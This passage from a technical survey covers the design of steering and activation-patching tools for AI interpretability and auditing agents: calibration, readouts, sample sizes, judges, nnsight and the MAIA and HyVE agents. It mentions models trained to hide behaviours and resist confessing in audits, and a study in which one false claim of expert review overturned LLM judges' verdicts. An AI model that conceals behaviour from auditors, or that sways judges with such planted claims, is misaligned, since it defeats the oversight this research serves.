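The sweep measured how often steering exposed the true behaviour, but not how often it produced a convincing false confession. This mattered in the later audits, where models steered with the honesty vector often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and agents spent their time on these false leads. Adding a few models with no hidden behaviour to the sweep would have shown how false confessions increase with strength. The benchmark uses two types of training against confession, and all 12 models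 in the sweep had received the same type, so the results don't show whether strengths of 0.75 and 1.25 suit models trained with the other.

### Searching for the strongest coherent setting

A designer who has no models with known behaviours can calibrate on coherence alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes such a procedure for steering a fine-tuned model with the average difference between its activations and those of the original model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* first rescales this difference to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations, leaving out the first three tokens because their activations are often abnormally long. A factor of 1 then adds a vector as long as a typical activation. The procedure looks for

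$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha : \text{at least 8 of 10 replies are coherent}\}.$$

The code finds the factor by binary search between 0 and 100. It tests the midpoint, keeps the upper half of the range if the replies pass and the lower half if they fail, and repeats this for ten steps. At each step the model writes ten replies to "Tell me a story?", and GPT-5-nano judges whether each is coherent. The code then runs a five-step search for each of two more prompts, over a range from 0 to twice the first result. The final factor is the average of the three results.

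This takes 200 replies per direction, and the result is still approximate. Ten halvings of a range of 100 leave an interval of about 0.1, which is coarse if the right factor is near 0.5. The test is also noisy. A strength at which only 70% of replies are coherent still passes 38% of the time, and the search never returns to a half it wrongly discarded. Averaging the three results adds another error, because unless they are all equal, at least one prompt gets more steering than the limit its own search found.

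The choice of judge mattered little. When the researchers repeated the search with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on some of the models, the strengths correlated at 0.93 with those from GPT-5-nano, which allowed slightly stronger steering. The procedure's main advantage is that the judge is given no information about the fine-tuning, so nobody can tune the strength towards the right answer. But the strongest coherent setting may be past the point where the trait is clearest, if the curve in *What Can We Actually Steer?* is typical.

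Testing every strength on every feature takes a lot of compute when there are many candidates. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a two-stage search that takes less. The experimenters first steered with 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of activations at the layer. They then tried 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75 in the same units, on the 40 features that had produced the behaviour most strongly. For each feature, they kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. This reduced the number of combinations tested from 15,000 to 1,600, but it misses any feature that works only at strengths well above or below 0.4.

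### Who chooses the number

If the designer calibrates the strength and hides it from the agent, as in AuditBench, the agent's calls are simple and its results are comparable. The designer calibrates only once, but the calibration covers only the directions and target models prepared in advance. The agent is also likely to read too much into a null result. Steering may have had no effect only because 0.75 was too weak for this model, and the agent can't check whether it was.

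Letting the agent choose the strength freely takes the designer almost no work and lets the agent follow up an odd result with a weaker or stronger intervention. But an agent with no sense of scale may start at a strength that makes the text incoherent, and then interpret that text anyway. Steered text often contains words related to the direction even when it makes no sense, so the agent could mistake incoherent text about secrets for evidence of a secret.

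As with layers, free choice of strength also lets the agent keep trying values until one confirms its hypothesis. If an irrelevant direction has a 5% chance of seeming to work at any one strength, nine independent attempts give it a 37% chance of seeming to work at least once. Trial and error can also succeed without any understanding. In the interviews by Labarta and colleagues, all eight participants corrected both of a vision model's errors by adjusting features with a slider, sometimes without identifying what was wrong or which feature was responsible. Reaching the desired output is therefore weak evidence that the user has understood the cause. Kelkar and colleagues used a better method, choosing each coefficient on one half of their questions and keeping it fixed for the test on the other half, although some test questions had also appeared in the tuning half of another repetition.

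The third design is a tool that returns a whole sweep, so the agent can see where the effect begins, where it peaks and where the text breaks down. With nine strengths and five replies of 100 tokens at each, a sweep takes 45 runs and returns about 4,500 tokens, which is practical for an occasional call but not for every one. A coarse grid can still miss a narrow peak. In the study of resistance to steering, for example, self-correction was most common in a small window just below the calibrated strength. An agent may also quote the most dramatic reply and ignore the other 44, so the tool should return an effect score and a coherence score for every strength.

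A tool could measure coherence with cross-entropy, which is how improbable a text is to a language model, instead of using a judge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that under uniform steering, cross-entropy rose and a judge's coherence scores fell as the coefficient increased. Cross-entropy would probably miss loops, though, because repeated text is easy to predict.

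A short menu of tested settings is a sensible compromise. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), about steering the mood of fiction between calm and storm, reports testing eight strengths, from 0.05 to 0.5 of the stream's length, at each of 28 layers. The experimenters kept eight of these 224 combinations for the system to choose from while writing. An auditing tool could similarly offer weak, medium and strong settings that the designer has checked for coherence, and reserve the full sweep for results the agent wants to report. If the code limits the strength, as in the system by Desai and colleagues, the result should include the strength actually applied. Otherwise, requests for 20 and 50 might return the same output, and the agent would conclude that the effect had levelled off.

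### Zero, random and reversed directions

The simplest control is an intervention that should change nothing. This means a coefficient of 0 for steering, a factor of 1 for a call that multiplies a feature's strength, and the feature's current strength for clamping, as in the test for a missing SAE error. With sampling off, the output should match the normal output exactly, and any difference points to a bug. With sampling on, a set of unsteered replies shows how often the supposed effect occurs without steering. The study of resistance to steering found no self-corrections in 7,892 unsteered replies, so even the 2.7% rate under steering was clearly a result of the intervention.

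Steering with a random direction of equal length tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect. Kelkar and colleagues used ten random directions and measured sycophancy as the log-probability of the answer that agreed with the user minus that of the other answer. On Gemma, the random directions lowered this score by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between directions. The three role directions they had expected to reduce sycophancy lowered it by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than the random average. On Qwen, the random directions lowered the score by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the same three role directions lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than that. Part of the apparent reduction in Qwen's sycophancy may therefore be a general effect of perturbing the model.

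These numbers also show why a single random direction isn't enough. On Qwen, a random direction whose effect is one standard deviation below the average would lower the score by 1.67, while one whose effect is a standard deviation above it would raise the score by 0.15. An agent that tested only the second would wrongly conclude that random pushes don't reduce sycophancy. A tool should automatically run several random directions, applying each at the same layer and tokens as the real direction, with an added vector of the same length.

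Reversing the sign tests whether the direction works like a scale. If adding it makes the model more sycophantic and subtracting it makes the model less so, general damage is an unlikely explanation. If both signs have the same effect, damage becomes much more likely. A missing reversal is weaker evidence, because there may be little room to move one way. For instance, Qwen already agreed with users 84% of the time, so its rate could hardly rise. In the fiction experiment, moving from calm to storm was easier than moving from storm to calm.

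The sign that produces an effect can differ between models. Steering towards the roles Scientist and Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but reducing it in Qwen required steering away from them. An agent should therefore test both signs on each target model, even when the direction's name suggests which one will work.

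## What the call returns: sampled text, probabilities or logit differences

In the toy model, setting $a$ to its mean halves the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", from 3 to 1.5, but "Paris" is still the more likely word. If the tool returns only the target model's most likely completion, the agent sees "Paris" with and without the ablation and will probably conclude that the component does nothing. A different *readout* (the quantity that a call measures and returns), such as the logit difference, would have shown a large effect from the same two runs.

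### What each readout measures

Let $z_i$ and $p_i$ be the logit and probability of token $i$ in the normal run, and $z'_i$ and $p'_i$ the same quantities under the intervention.

*Sampled text* is a reply that the software draws from $p'$ one token at a time. It can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted, because nobody has to guess the answer in advance. It also suits behaviour that takes many tokens to appear. For example, one hidden behaviour in the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues is becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on, which no single next-token probability would show.

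*Top-k token probabilities* are the $k$ most likely next tokens with their values of $p'_i$. They don't require a guess either, and they can include tokens that would hardly ever be sampled. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a Qwen model that had learned to love cats from training on number sequences. The experimenters inserted the average activation difference between the fine-tuned and original models into a short artificial prompt and looked at the next-token probabilities. An arrow came first with 95%, and "cat" came fifth with at most 1.2%. A sampled token would almost always have been the arrow, and a top-3 list would have missed "cat".

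*Probability change* is $\Delta p_i = p'_i - p_i$ for a token that the agent names. If several words would express the same answer, the tool can add them up first. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) does this with a set $C$ of words that fit an idiom's figurative meaning and another set that fits its literal meaning:

$$\Delta F = \sum_{i \in C} p'_i - \sum_{i \in C} p_i$$

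*Logit difference* compares two named tokens $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{LD} = z_A - z_B = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

A logit difference shows which of two candidates the model favours and by how much. A difference of 3 in favour of "Paris" over "Rome" means that "Paris" is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable.

*Divergence* compares the whole output distributions, so it needs no candidates. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

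$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

It is zero if the intervention changed nothing, and it gives no indication of what changed. A symmetric relative, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures both distributions against their average $m$:

$$d_{\text{JS}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p'\,\|\,m)}$$

Haklay and colleagues used this distance to test whether two attention heads do the same job. They swapped weights between the heads and measured how far the model's next-token distribution moved. Divergence suits this test because any change in the distribution counts against the heads being interchangeable.

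The *normalised patching effect*, the measure $N$ from the noising experiments, is the change the patch causes divided by the gap between the two unpatched runs. It works for any of these readouts and makes results comparable across prompts, but it fails when the unpatched runs hardly differ. If their logit differences were 3.0 and 2.9, a trivial change of 0.05 would score 0.5, the same as patching the Italy value of $a$ into the France run. A tool should therefore return the gap as well.

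### One ablation, several sizes

The next table applies these readouts to the toy model, with the normalised effect in brackets:

| Readout | France prompt | Mean ablation | Italy value patched in | Italy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word | Paris | Paris | tie | Rome |
| Logit difference | 3 | 1.5 (0.25) | 0 (0.50) | −3 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 95% | 82% (0.15) | 50% (0.50) | 5% |
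| Log-probability of "Paris" | −0.05 | −0.20 (0.05) | −0.69 (0.21) | −3.05 |
| KL divergence from the France run | 0 | 0.08 (0.03) | 0.50 (0.18) | 2.72 |

The mean ablation closes 25% of the gap between the prompts by one measure and 3% by another. Both numbers are correct, but an agent that compares 25% from one tool with 5% from another would be comparing metrics rather than components.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, because components add to the residual stream and the logits are nearly a linear function of that stream. A component can easily add 2 to a logit difference, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting point. In the toy model, going from 3 to 5 raises the probability of "Paris" by 4 percentage points,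 while going from −1 to 1 raises it by 46.

Probability can also hide components that work against the answer. On the Italy prompt, where "Paris" starts at 5%, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises "Paris" by 22 points, but one that subtracts 2 lowers it by only 4, because a probability can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in the GPT-2 circuit for the John and Mary sentences, which has two negative name movers, heads that push against the correct name. Using counterfactual prompts made by swapping words, they detected both heads with logit difference but only one with probability.

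Readouts that record only whether the top answer flipped are even cruder. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues for measuring the fractional fall in logit difference rather than the share of flipped predictions on the same task. The average logit difference on that task is about 3.5, which makes the correct name 33 times as probable as the other name. A patch could remove 90% of that difference on an average prompt without flipping the prediction.

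### How many samples a small effect takes

An agent that gets only sampled words can still detect the mean ablation, but it needs a lot of them. The chance that an experiment detects a real effect is its *power*. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), a paper on judging machine translation, gives a short introduction to the idea. Power rises with the size of the true difference and the number of samples, and falls with noise. To compare two rates $p$ and $p'$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about

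$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p(1-p) + p'(1-p')\,\big]}{(p - p')^2}$$

samples, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For 95.3% and 81.8%, $n$ is 84. The agent would need 168 samples in total, whereas one forward pass per condition gives both probabilities exactly. If the ablation had lowered the logit difference only to 2.5, the sampling experiment would need about 1,120 samples per condition.

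Tools usually return far fewer samples. If the agent gets one word from each condition, both words are "Paris" 78% of the time. With five samples per condition, even four against zero barely reaches significance. The same paper on translation warns that when experimenters keep running underpowered tests, a larger share of their significant results is wrong. This warning applies to an agent that makes dozens of small comparisons.

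A forward pass can't always replace sampling. Confessions can take any number of forms, so if steering raises their rate from 5% to 18%, the agent has to read or score about 84 replies per condition, by the same calculation, to detect the change. Large effects need far fewer replies. One was enough when Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, because the normal model would almost never write that.

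Averaging several replies per prompt is usually worth the compute. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, and that averaging it away can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends sampling several replies, using next-token probabilities where possible, and comparing conditions question by question. But replies to the same prompt are related, and error bars that treat them as if they came from separate prompts are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. To account for related questions, it estimates the error by resampling whole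 questions with all their paraphrases.

A forward pass has some numerical noise. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured how much changing one attention head alters the effect of another. They then repeated the computations in reverse order with a different batch size, which should not change the results. Of 268 control pairs, which included heads with no known role in the task, only 111 gave results more than ten times as large as this noise. The typical control result was about 0.0002 logits. If a tool prints six decimals without a noise level, it may lead the agent to explain rounding errors as if they were real effects.

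### When the logit difference misleads

The logit difference can rise by the same amount whether an intervention restores information or destroys it, which matters most for denoising. Suppose an agent wants to restore "Paris" on the Italy prompt, whose state is (1, 4). Copying $a$ from the France run gives (4, 4) and raises the logit difference from −3 to 0. Zeroing the whole state gives (0, 0) and also raises the difference to 0. By this measure, both interventions close half of the gap.

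Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this happens easily because the counterfactual run puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so almost any damage lowers that answer's logit and improves the difference. They recommend checking the two answers separately. Here the logit for "Paris" rises from 1 to 4 in the real restoration and falls from 1 to 0 in the damaged run. In a real model, the damage would usually also spread probability over thousands of other words.

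An agent that tracks only the logit difference between two words can also miss a third word that becomes more likely than both. In the steering example with "pasta", a coefficient of 5 makes the model output "pasta" 98% of the time. It also gives "Rome" a logit of 6 and "Paris" a logit of −1, so the logit difference goes from 3 to −7, a normalised effect of 1.67. From these figures alone, the agent might wrongly report that steering replaced Paris with Rome very effectively.

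The logit difference can also stay the same when an intervention changes the model's output. If an intervention subtracts 10 from the logits of both cities, their difference remains 3, but "pasta", which starts at −5, becomes the most likely word at 72%. This insensitivity is often useful because it lets an experimenter ignore components that only make the model more likely to name some city. It becomes a problem when the agent treats an unchanged logit difference as evidence that the model is undamaged. A simple fix is to also return the total probability of all words other than the two cities.

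Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is harder to fix. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" begin with the same word, so a comparison at the first token finds nothing. If the agent has a particular reply $y$ in mind, the tool can score all of it without sampling:

$$\ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked features with this kind of score. But it measures how likely the model is to use that exact wording, and a model can become much more sycophantic without becoming more likely to produce one particular sycophantic sentence, so there is no good substitute for generating text when measuring open-ended behaviour.

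### Putting both runs side by side

The AuditBench steering tool returns both a steered and an unsteered reply, which helps because an agent can't judge the steered one without knowing what the model normally writes. The agent in the study of narrow fine-tuning likewise starts with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. Returning the pair automatically is better than leaving the agent to request a baseline, because an agent short of calls may skip it.

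A pair of replies, one steered and one normal, can still mislead. Two ordinary replies to the same prompt usually differ in wording, examples and length, so the agent will always find a difference, even if steering had no effect. Two normal replies and two steered ones would at least show how much variation to expect. The tool can also reduce the variation by using the same random numbers in both runs. In the toy model, independent samples differ 21% of the time, and in almost a fifth of those cases the ablated run is the one that says "Paris". With shared random numbers, the words differ only when the ablation changed "Paris" to "Rome", and about 58 samples per condition are enough instead of 84. This helps less in longer replies, because the texts diverge after the first differing token.

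The AuditBench tool cuts the steered reply off at 100 tokens, but its description mentions no such limit for the normal reply. An agent could mistake a missing conclusion for an effect of steering, and it would miss anything the steered model would have written after the cutoff. The tool should cut both replies at the same point and mark the cut. It also keeps separate histories for the steered and normal conversations, which is sensible because the steered model's context should include its own earlier replies. But by the third turn, those replies influence the output as well as the steering itself, so the first turn gives the cleanest comparison.

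### Strings, tensors and the agent's context

Anthropic advises tool designers to return meaningful context and to keep responses token-efficient. These goals conflict for intervention calls. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. If a tool patches each of these components and returns ten token probabilities per patch, the agent gets 1,560 numbers for a single pair of prompts. With one logit difference per patch, it gets 156, and the important ones are much easier to find. At 100 tokens each, the 168 replies from the calculation above would take up 16,800 tokens, while a summary such as "80 of 84 normal replies and 69 of 84 ablated replies" takes about 20. The tool could add a few replies to the summary, chosen at random because the most striking ones would make the agent overestimate the effect.

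Long returns add up because everything the agent has read usually stays in its context. Haklay and colleagues' agent made an average of 14.2 calls per component. If each call had returned 5,000 tokens, the results alone would have averaged 71,000 tokens per component. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* warns that tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads a request.

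A raw tensor (the full array of numbers) is too long to print, since GPT-2's 50,000 or so logits for a single position would take about 250,000 tokens of context. If the agent writes code, the tool can save the tensor and return its name, so the agent can compute a new metric later without running the model again. An agent with ready-made functions needs a formatted string, and rounding the numbers in that string can hide an effect. In the "pasta" example, the first unit of steering raises the probability of "pasta" from 0.01% to 0.5%, about a fortyfold increase, but both values are 0% when rounded to whole percentages. Log-probabilities of −9.0 and −5.3 would have made the change obvious.

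A call that returns an average should also return a measure of spread, for a similar reason. In a typical run by Kadu and colleagues, changing the first head altered the second head's effect by an average (root mean square) of 2.6% of its usual size. The largest change in a typical run was 17%. An agent that knew only the average might rely on the effect staying constant in the case where it changed most.

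### Whether the tool should interpret the result

Agents sometimes misread correct measurements. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) had agents search for the SAE feature that best matches a given concept. One agent, looking for a Portuguese feature, sensibly tested the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a feature that was stronger on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Another agent, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, found that its candidate had a strength of 70.25 on a medical history that contained no symptoms, but dismissed this as negligible in its report.

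A tool could prevent the first mistake by returning the line "stronger on a control text than on the target", which only compares two numbers. Verdicts like "NECESSARY", which the description of `run_patching` attaches to any fall in probability, are much stronger claims, and an agent may defer to them.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that models defer in this way. It studies language-model judges that decide whether another agent has completed a task and can run code or query databases to check. Adding one false sentence to the prompt, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right. For the two Claude judges, most of these reversals came after the judge had investigated and stated the correct conclusion in its own words.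 A note asserting that a problem was present moved the judge far more than a note asking it to check for the problem, and "definitely" moved it more than "might". The experiment didn't involve intervention calls, but a confident verdict in a tool's output is similar enough to these notes that designers should avoid it.

The result also supports giving the scoring of steered text to a separate model. An agent that has spent 20 calls on the theory that a model is secretly sycophantic is a poor judge of whether the next reply is sycophantic. A separate judge hasn't seen the theory, as long as the agent can't slip it into the request. (MAIA has a separate model describe images for a similar reason.)

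Blindness comes in degrees, however. The judge that Tan and colleagues used, GPT-4o, has to know the target concept in order to rate it. What it doesn't know is which text came from which condition. It receives the normal reply, the steered reply and a reply steered with a random direction of the same length, all under neutral labels, and rates each from 0 to 4 for relevance to the concept. With $T$ for the average ratings, the score is

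$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{steered}} - \max(T_{\text{normal}},\, T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right).$$

Ratings of 3.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would give a score of 60. Subtracting the higher of the two controls is a good safeguard. But the outer maximum turns every negative result into 0, so a feature that suppresses the concept gets the same score as one that does nothing. An agent needs the three ratings as well as the score.

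If the agent has no concept to test yet, the tool can instead prompt the judge to describe how two groups of unlabelled replies differ. This is the only version in which the judge gets no information about the hypothesis. It would probably miss subtle differences.

Tan and colleagues have the judge assess damage separately from relevance by rating how well each reply still follows the instruction and flagging degenerate text. One combined score would be inadequate, as the benchmark's task about real estate listings shows. One agent chose a feature that brought up the concept better but raised the share of degenerate replies from 32.5% to 52.5%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) separates the scores more strictly, with one call to the judge for the concept and another for fluency and coherence. Both calls instruct the judge to score only the continuation, so a concept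 already in the prompt doesn't count as an effect of steering.

A judge adds its own errors. Suppose it detects a behaviour in 90% of the replies that show it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. True rates of 95% and 82% then look like 86% and 75%, and the number of samples needed per condition rises from 84 to 205. A larger sample makes up for these errors only if the judge is equally unreliable in both conditions. If it makes more mistakes on garbled text, the scores for steered replies will be biased however many samples the agent takes. A tool's designer can estimate the judge's error rates on replies that people have labelled. The designer can also use the null test from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which compares two samples from the same model. If the judge finds a difference between two sets of unsteered replies, it will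 find one in the agent's experiments too.

### What to put in the return value

For the mean ablation in the toy model, a good return value might look like this:

```
applied:      a at last token, 4.00 -> 2.50 (mean of 2 reference prompts)
logit diff:   " Paris" minus " Rome", 3.00 -> 1.50
comparison:   Italy prompt -3.00, normalised effect 0.25
log-probs:    " Paris" -0.05 -> -0.20, " Rome" -3.05 -> -1.70
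other tokens: 0% -> 0% of total probability
top token:    " Paris" -> " Paris" (unchanged)
warnings:     none
```

This return value takes up little context and lets the agent notice most of the problems described above. Its first line should come from the values the code actually wrote, because a copy of the request would repeat any mistake in it. Kadu and colleagues likewise recommend recording the internal states an intervention produced as well as the readouts. For generated text, the return value should also include the number of replies, the sampling settings, any truncation and a coherence score for each condition.

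Most of the evidence for including these fields is indirect. The experiments above tested metrics, judges and agents, but none compared the same agent using the same intervention call with and without a particular field.

| What to return | Mistake it should prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The edit as the code applied it | Treating a misplaced edit as a null result | Argued |
| Normal and counterfactual readouts | Reading a large normalised effect into a tiny gap | Follows from the definition |
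| Logit difference with both log-probabilities | Mistaking damage for a restored answer | Argued by Heimersheim and Nanda; Zhang and Nanda tested how metrics disagree |
| Number of samples and an error estimate | Explaining a difference that is only chance | Follows from the sampling calculation |
| Ratings by a judge that doesn't know the condition | Seeing the expected effect in ambiguous text | Brown and colleagues tested the bias in judges of other tasks |
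| A separate coherence warning | Taking broken text for a strong effect | Tan and colleagues observed both together; nobody tested the warning itself |
| Comparisons without a verdict | Deferring to the tool over the evidence | Argued from the results of Brown and colleagues |

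## Fixed functions or code: how much freedom the agent gets

The `run_patching` function patches one component at a time, so an agent that suspects a backup head can't remove two heads together to check. A designer could add an argument for that, but the agent will eventually need another experiment that nobody planned for. The alternative is to let the agent write code.

Designers can give the agent different amounts of freedom. A fixed function like `run_patching` or AuditBench's steering tool lets the agent fill in only the arguments. A helper library lets it write Python that calls functions the designers prepared. A general intervention library lets it write Python that reads and overwrites activations directly.

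### MAIA's helper library

MAIA, from *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), was an early agent with a helper library. It uses GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to explain what individual neurons in image models respond to. Its prompt describes two Python classes.

The `System` class makes a neuron callable. The agent passes `system.neuron` a list of images and gets back the neuron's highest activation on each one, along with a copy of the image in which the responsible region is highlighted. The `Tools` class supplies the images. It can find the 15 images in the ImageNet dataset that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a description, or edit one detail of a generated image. The agent combines these functions in a short program:

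```
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    images, prompts = tools.edit_images(
        ["a dog standing on the grass"], ["replace the dog with a lion"])
    activations, highlighted = system.neuron(images)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, highlighted, prompts, "")
```

Rott Shaham and colleagues correctly call such edits causal interventions, but the edits change only the image. The code only reads the neuron's activation, so MAIA can discover what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the rest of the model.

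Writing code let MAIA use the same library for other jobs. With a different task prompt, MAIA examined 50 neurons in a classifier that had learned to associate dog breeds with backgrounds, and picked out 22 that responded to a breed wherever the dog was. A new classifier trained on those 22 neurons was right 84% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73% for the original model.

Rott Shaham and colleagues removed some of MAIA's tools to find out which ones mattered. They scored each description by how strongly the neuron responded to new images chosen to fit it. On average, the full system scored higher than an agent with only real photographs or one with only generated images. For neurons in CLIP, an image model, the score was 2.34 with photographs alone and 3.62 with generated images alone, while for ResNet-152 the two were almost equal (3.53 and 3.56). Replacing the image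 generator, Stable Diffusion, with the better DALL-E 3 gave 4.34 and 4.64 on these two models, although it didn't help on a third. So the quality of the tools seems to have limited MAIA at least as much as its skill in using them.

To limit confirmation bias, one tool lets the agent have a new instance of GPT-4V, which has no access to earlier experiments, describe the highlighted regions. The function also takes a title for each image, and the documentation's examples use the prompts that generated the images as titles. The description is independent only if the code leaves those titles out of the request to GPT-4V.

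The bias appeared anyway. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any photograph had, then stopped and wrote a description that fitted this one image. The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing the agent to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in previous experiments. MAIA also drew conclusions from small samples, and the image tools sometimes failed to make the edits it requested, such as changing a person into a vase. An agent that doesn't check the edited image will attribute the result to a change that wasn't made.

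The documentation also has bugs. One example stores its images as `all_image` and then uses `all_images`, so an agent that copies it gets an error and can fix it. Another sends the describer the original images instead of the highlighted ones. If the code accepts them, the describer will describe the whole picture instead of the part that activates the neuron, and the agent has no way to notice.

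### How nnsight runs an agent's code

nnsight, the library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used to turn "truth" into "lie", lets code overwrite almost any value inside a model. It works with any model written in PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks. In plain PyTorch, the same experiment needs a *hook*, a function that PyTorch calls whenever the model reaches a certain component. The researcher has to write the hook, register it, run the model and remove the hook again.

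With nnsight, the code goes inside a block that starts with `with model.trace(prompt):`, called the *tracing context*. nnsight collects these lines and runs them during the model's forward pass, as the values they need become available. This is called deferred execution. In the original design, nnsight converted the block into a graph of operations, which it could store as a JSON file. According to the documentation for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, the code now runs in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs an activation the model hasn't computed yet. Values disappear when the block ends unless the code marks them with `.save()`.

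The following code, in the style of version 0.8.4, patches information about Italy into a prompt about France:

```
from nnsight import TransformersModel
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
paris = model.tokenizer(" Paris").input_ids[0]
rome = model.tokenizer(" Rome").input_ids[0]

with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    italy = model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -2].save()

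with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -2] = italy
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()

print(logits[paris] - logits[rome])
```

The first trace saves the residual stream after layer 6 (counting from 0) at the country's name, which is the second-to-last token. The second trace writes that value into the France prompt, and the last line prints the logit difference. To get a baseline, the agent also has to run the France prompt without the patch.

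A single trace can also hold several prompts, each in its own `tracer.invoke` block, and the model processes them together. In an example for version 0.6.2, one block uses the word embeddings that another block read from a different prompt.

Adding `remote=True` sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded. An agent on an ordinary computer can therefore experiment on models too large to run locally. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that a 530-billion-parameter model, for example, needs about a terabyte of GPU memory.

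### Mistakes in a patch of a few lines

Small slips in the France example would have very different consequences:

| Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| Leaving out `.save()` | The value is gone after the block, so the next line that needs it fails |
| Reading layer 5 and then layer 2 in one trace | nnsight stops with an `OutOfOrderError`, because the model has already passed layer 2 |
| Storing the layer's output as `hidden`, then writing `hidden = italy` | Python reuses the name and the model doesn't change, so the patch seems to have no effect |
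| Writing `h[6].output` when the hypothesis is about the layer's MLP | The patch replaces the whole residual stream at that token |
| Looking up "Paris" without the leading space | The code scores a different token |

The missing `.save()` and the wrong access order each cause one failed attempt. The other mistakes return an ordinary-looking number that measures something other than what the agent intended. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* calls the order of access a critical rule, but breaking it is one of the safer mistakes because nnsight enforces it.

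The switch from tuples to plain arrays, which caused silent bugs with Qwen and Llama layers, can also break code for GPT-2 in NDIF's *nnsight*. In the documentation for version 0.6.2, `output[0][:, -1]` means the last token's activation. In the documentation for version 0.8.4, it means the last of the 768 numbers at every token of the first prompt, so setting it to zero changes only one number per token. The older documentation uses the longer form `output[0][:, -1, :]`, which would fail in the newer version because it has one index too many for the array. Agents should therefore write out every index, so that this mismatch causes an error instead of a silent bug.

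Language models learn a library from whatever versions were in their training data, so they are likely to mix versions up. To address this, the nnsight project publishes a guide for AI agents, `CLAUDE.md`, which directs them to instructions for particular tasks. It also publishes a longer file about the library's internals and offers similar guidance as an add-on for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A designer should make sure that the guide matches the installed version of the library and have the agent print an activation's shape before writing to it.

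### HyVE: helpers inside a fixed workflow

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, an agent that can use helper functions, write its own intervention code or combine the two. HyVE gets a list of the components that matter for a task, with five examples of inputs and outputs, and has to explain what each component does.

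The target models come from a benchmark of 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles are known. Each transformer starts as a short program, such as one that computes, at every token, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A compiler converts the program into a transformer, and further training makes the weights more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues left out the task with John and Mary because an agent might remember the published answer.

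HyVE works on one component at a time. In the "x" task, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it studied the MLP in the first layer as follows:

1. *Observe.* The agent wrote code to compare the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which differed from each other by only 0.04 to 0.07.
2. *Hypothesise.* It proposed that the MLP detects whether a token is "x".
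3. *Validate.* It swapped the MLP's outputs between "x" and other tokens. The normalised effects were about 0.97 in one direction and 0.99 in the other, so it accepted the hypothesis.

If the evidence contradicts a hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in total. If none succeeds, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. At the end, the agent assigns each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for the MLP above, and describes the model's overall task.

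The validation helpers cover ablation, activation patching and interchange interventions. An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect the agent predicts from a proposed algorithm. The agent can read the helper files before writing code. It has five attempts to run code in each stage and receives the error message after a failure.

### Where HyVE fails

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four different language models as the agent:

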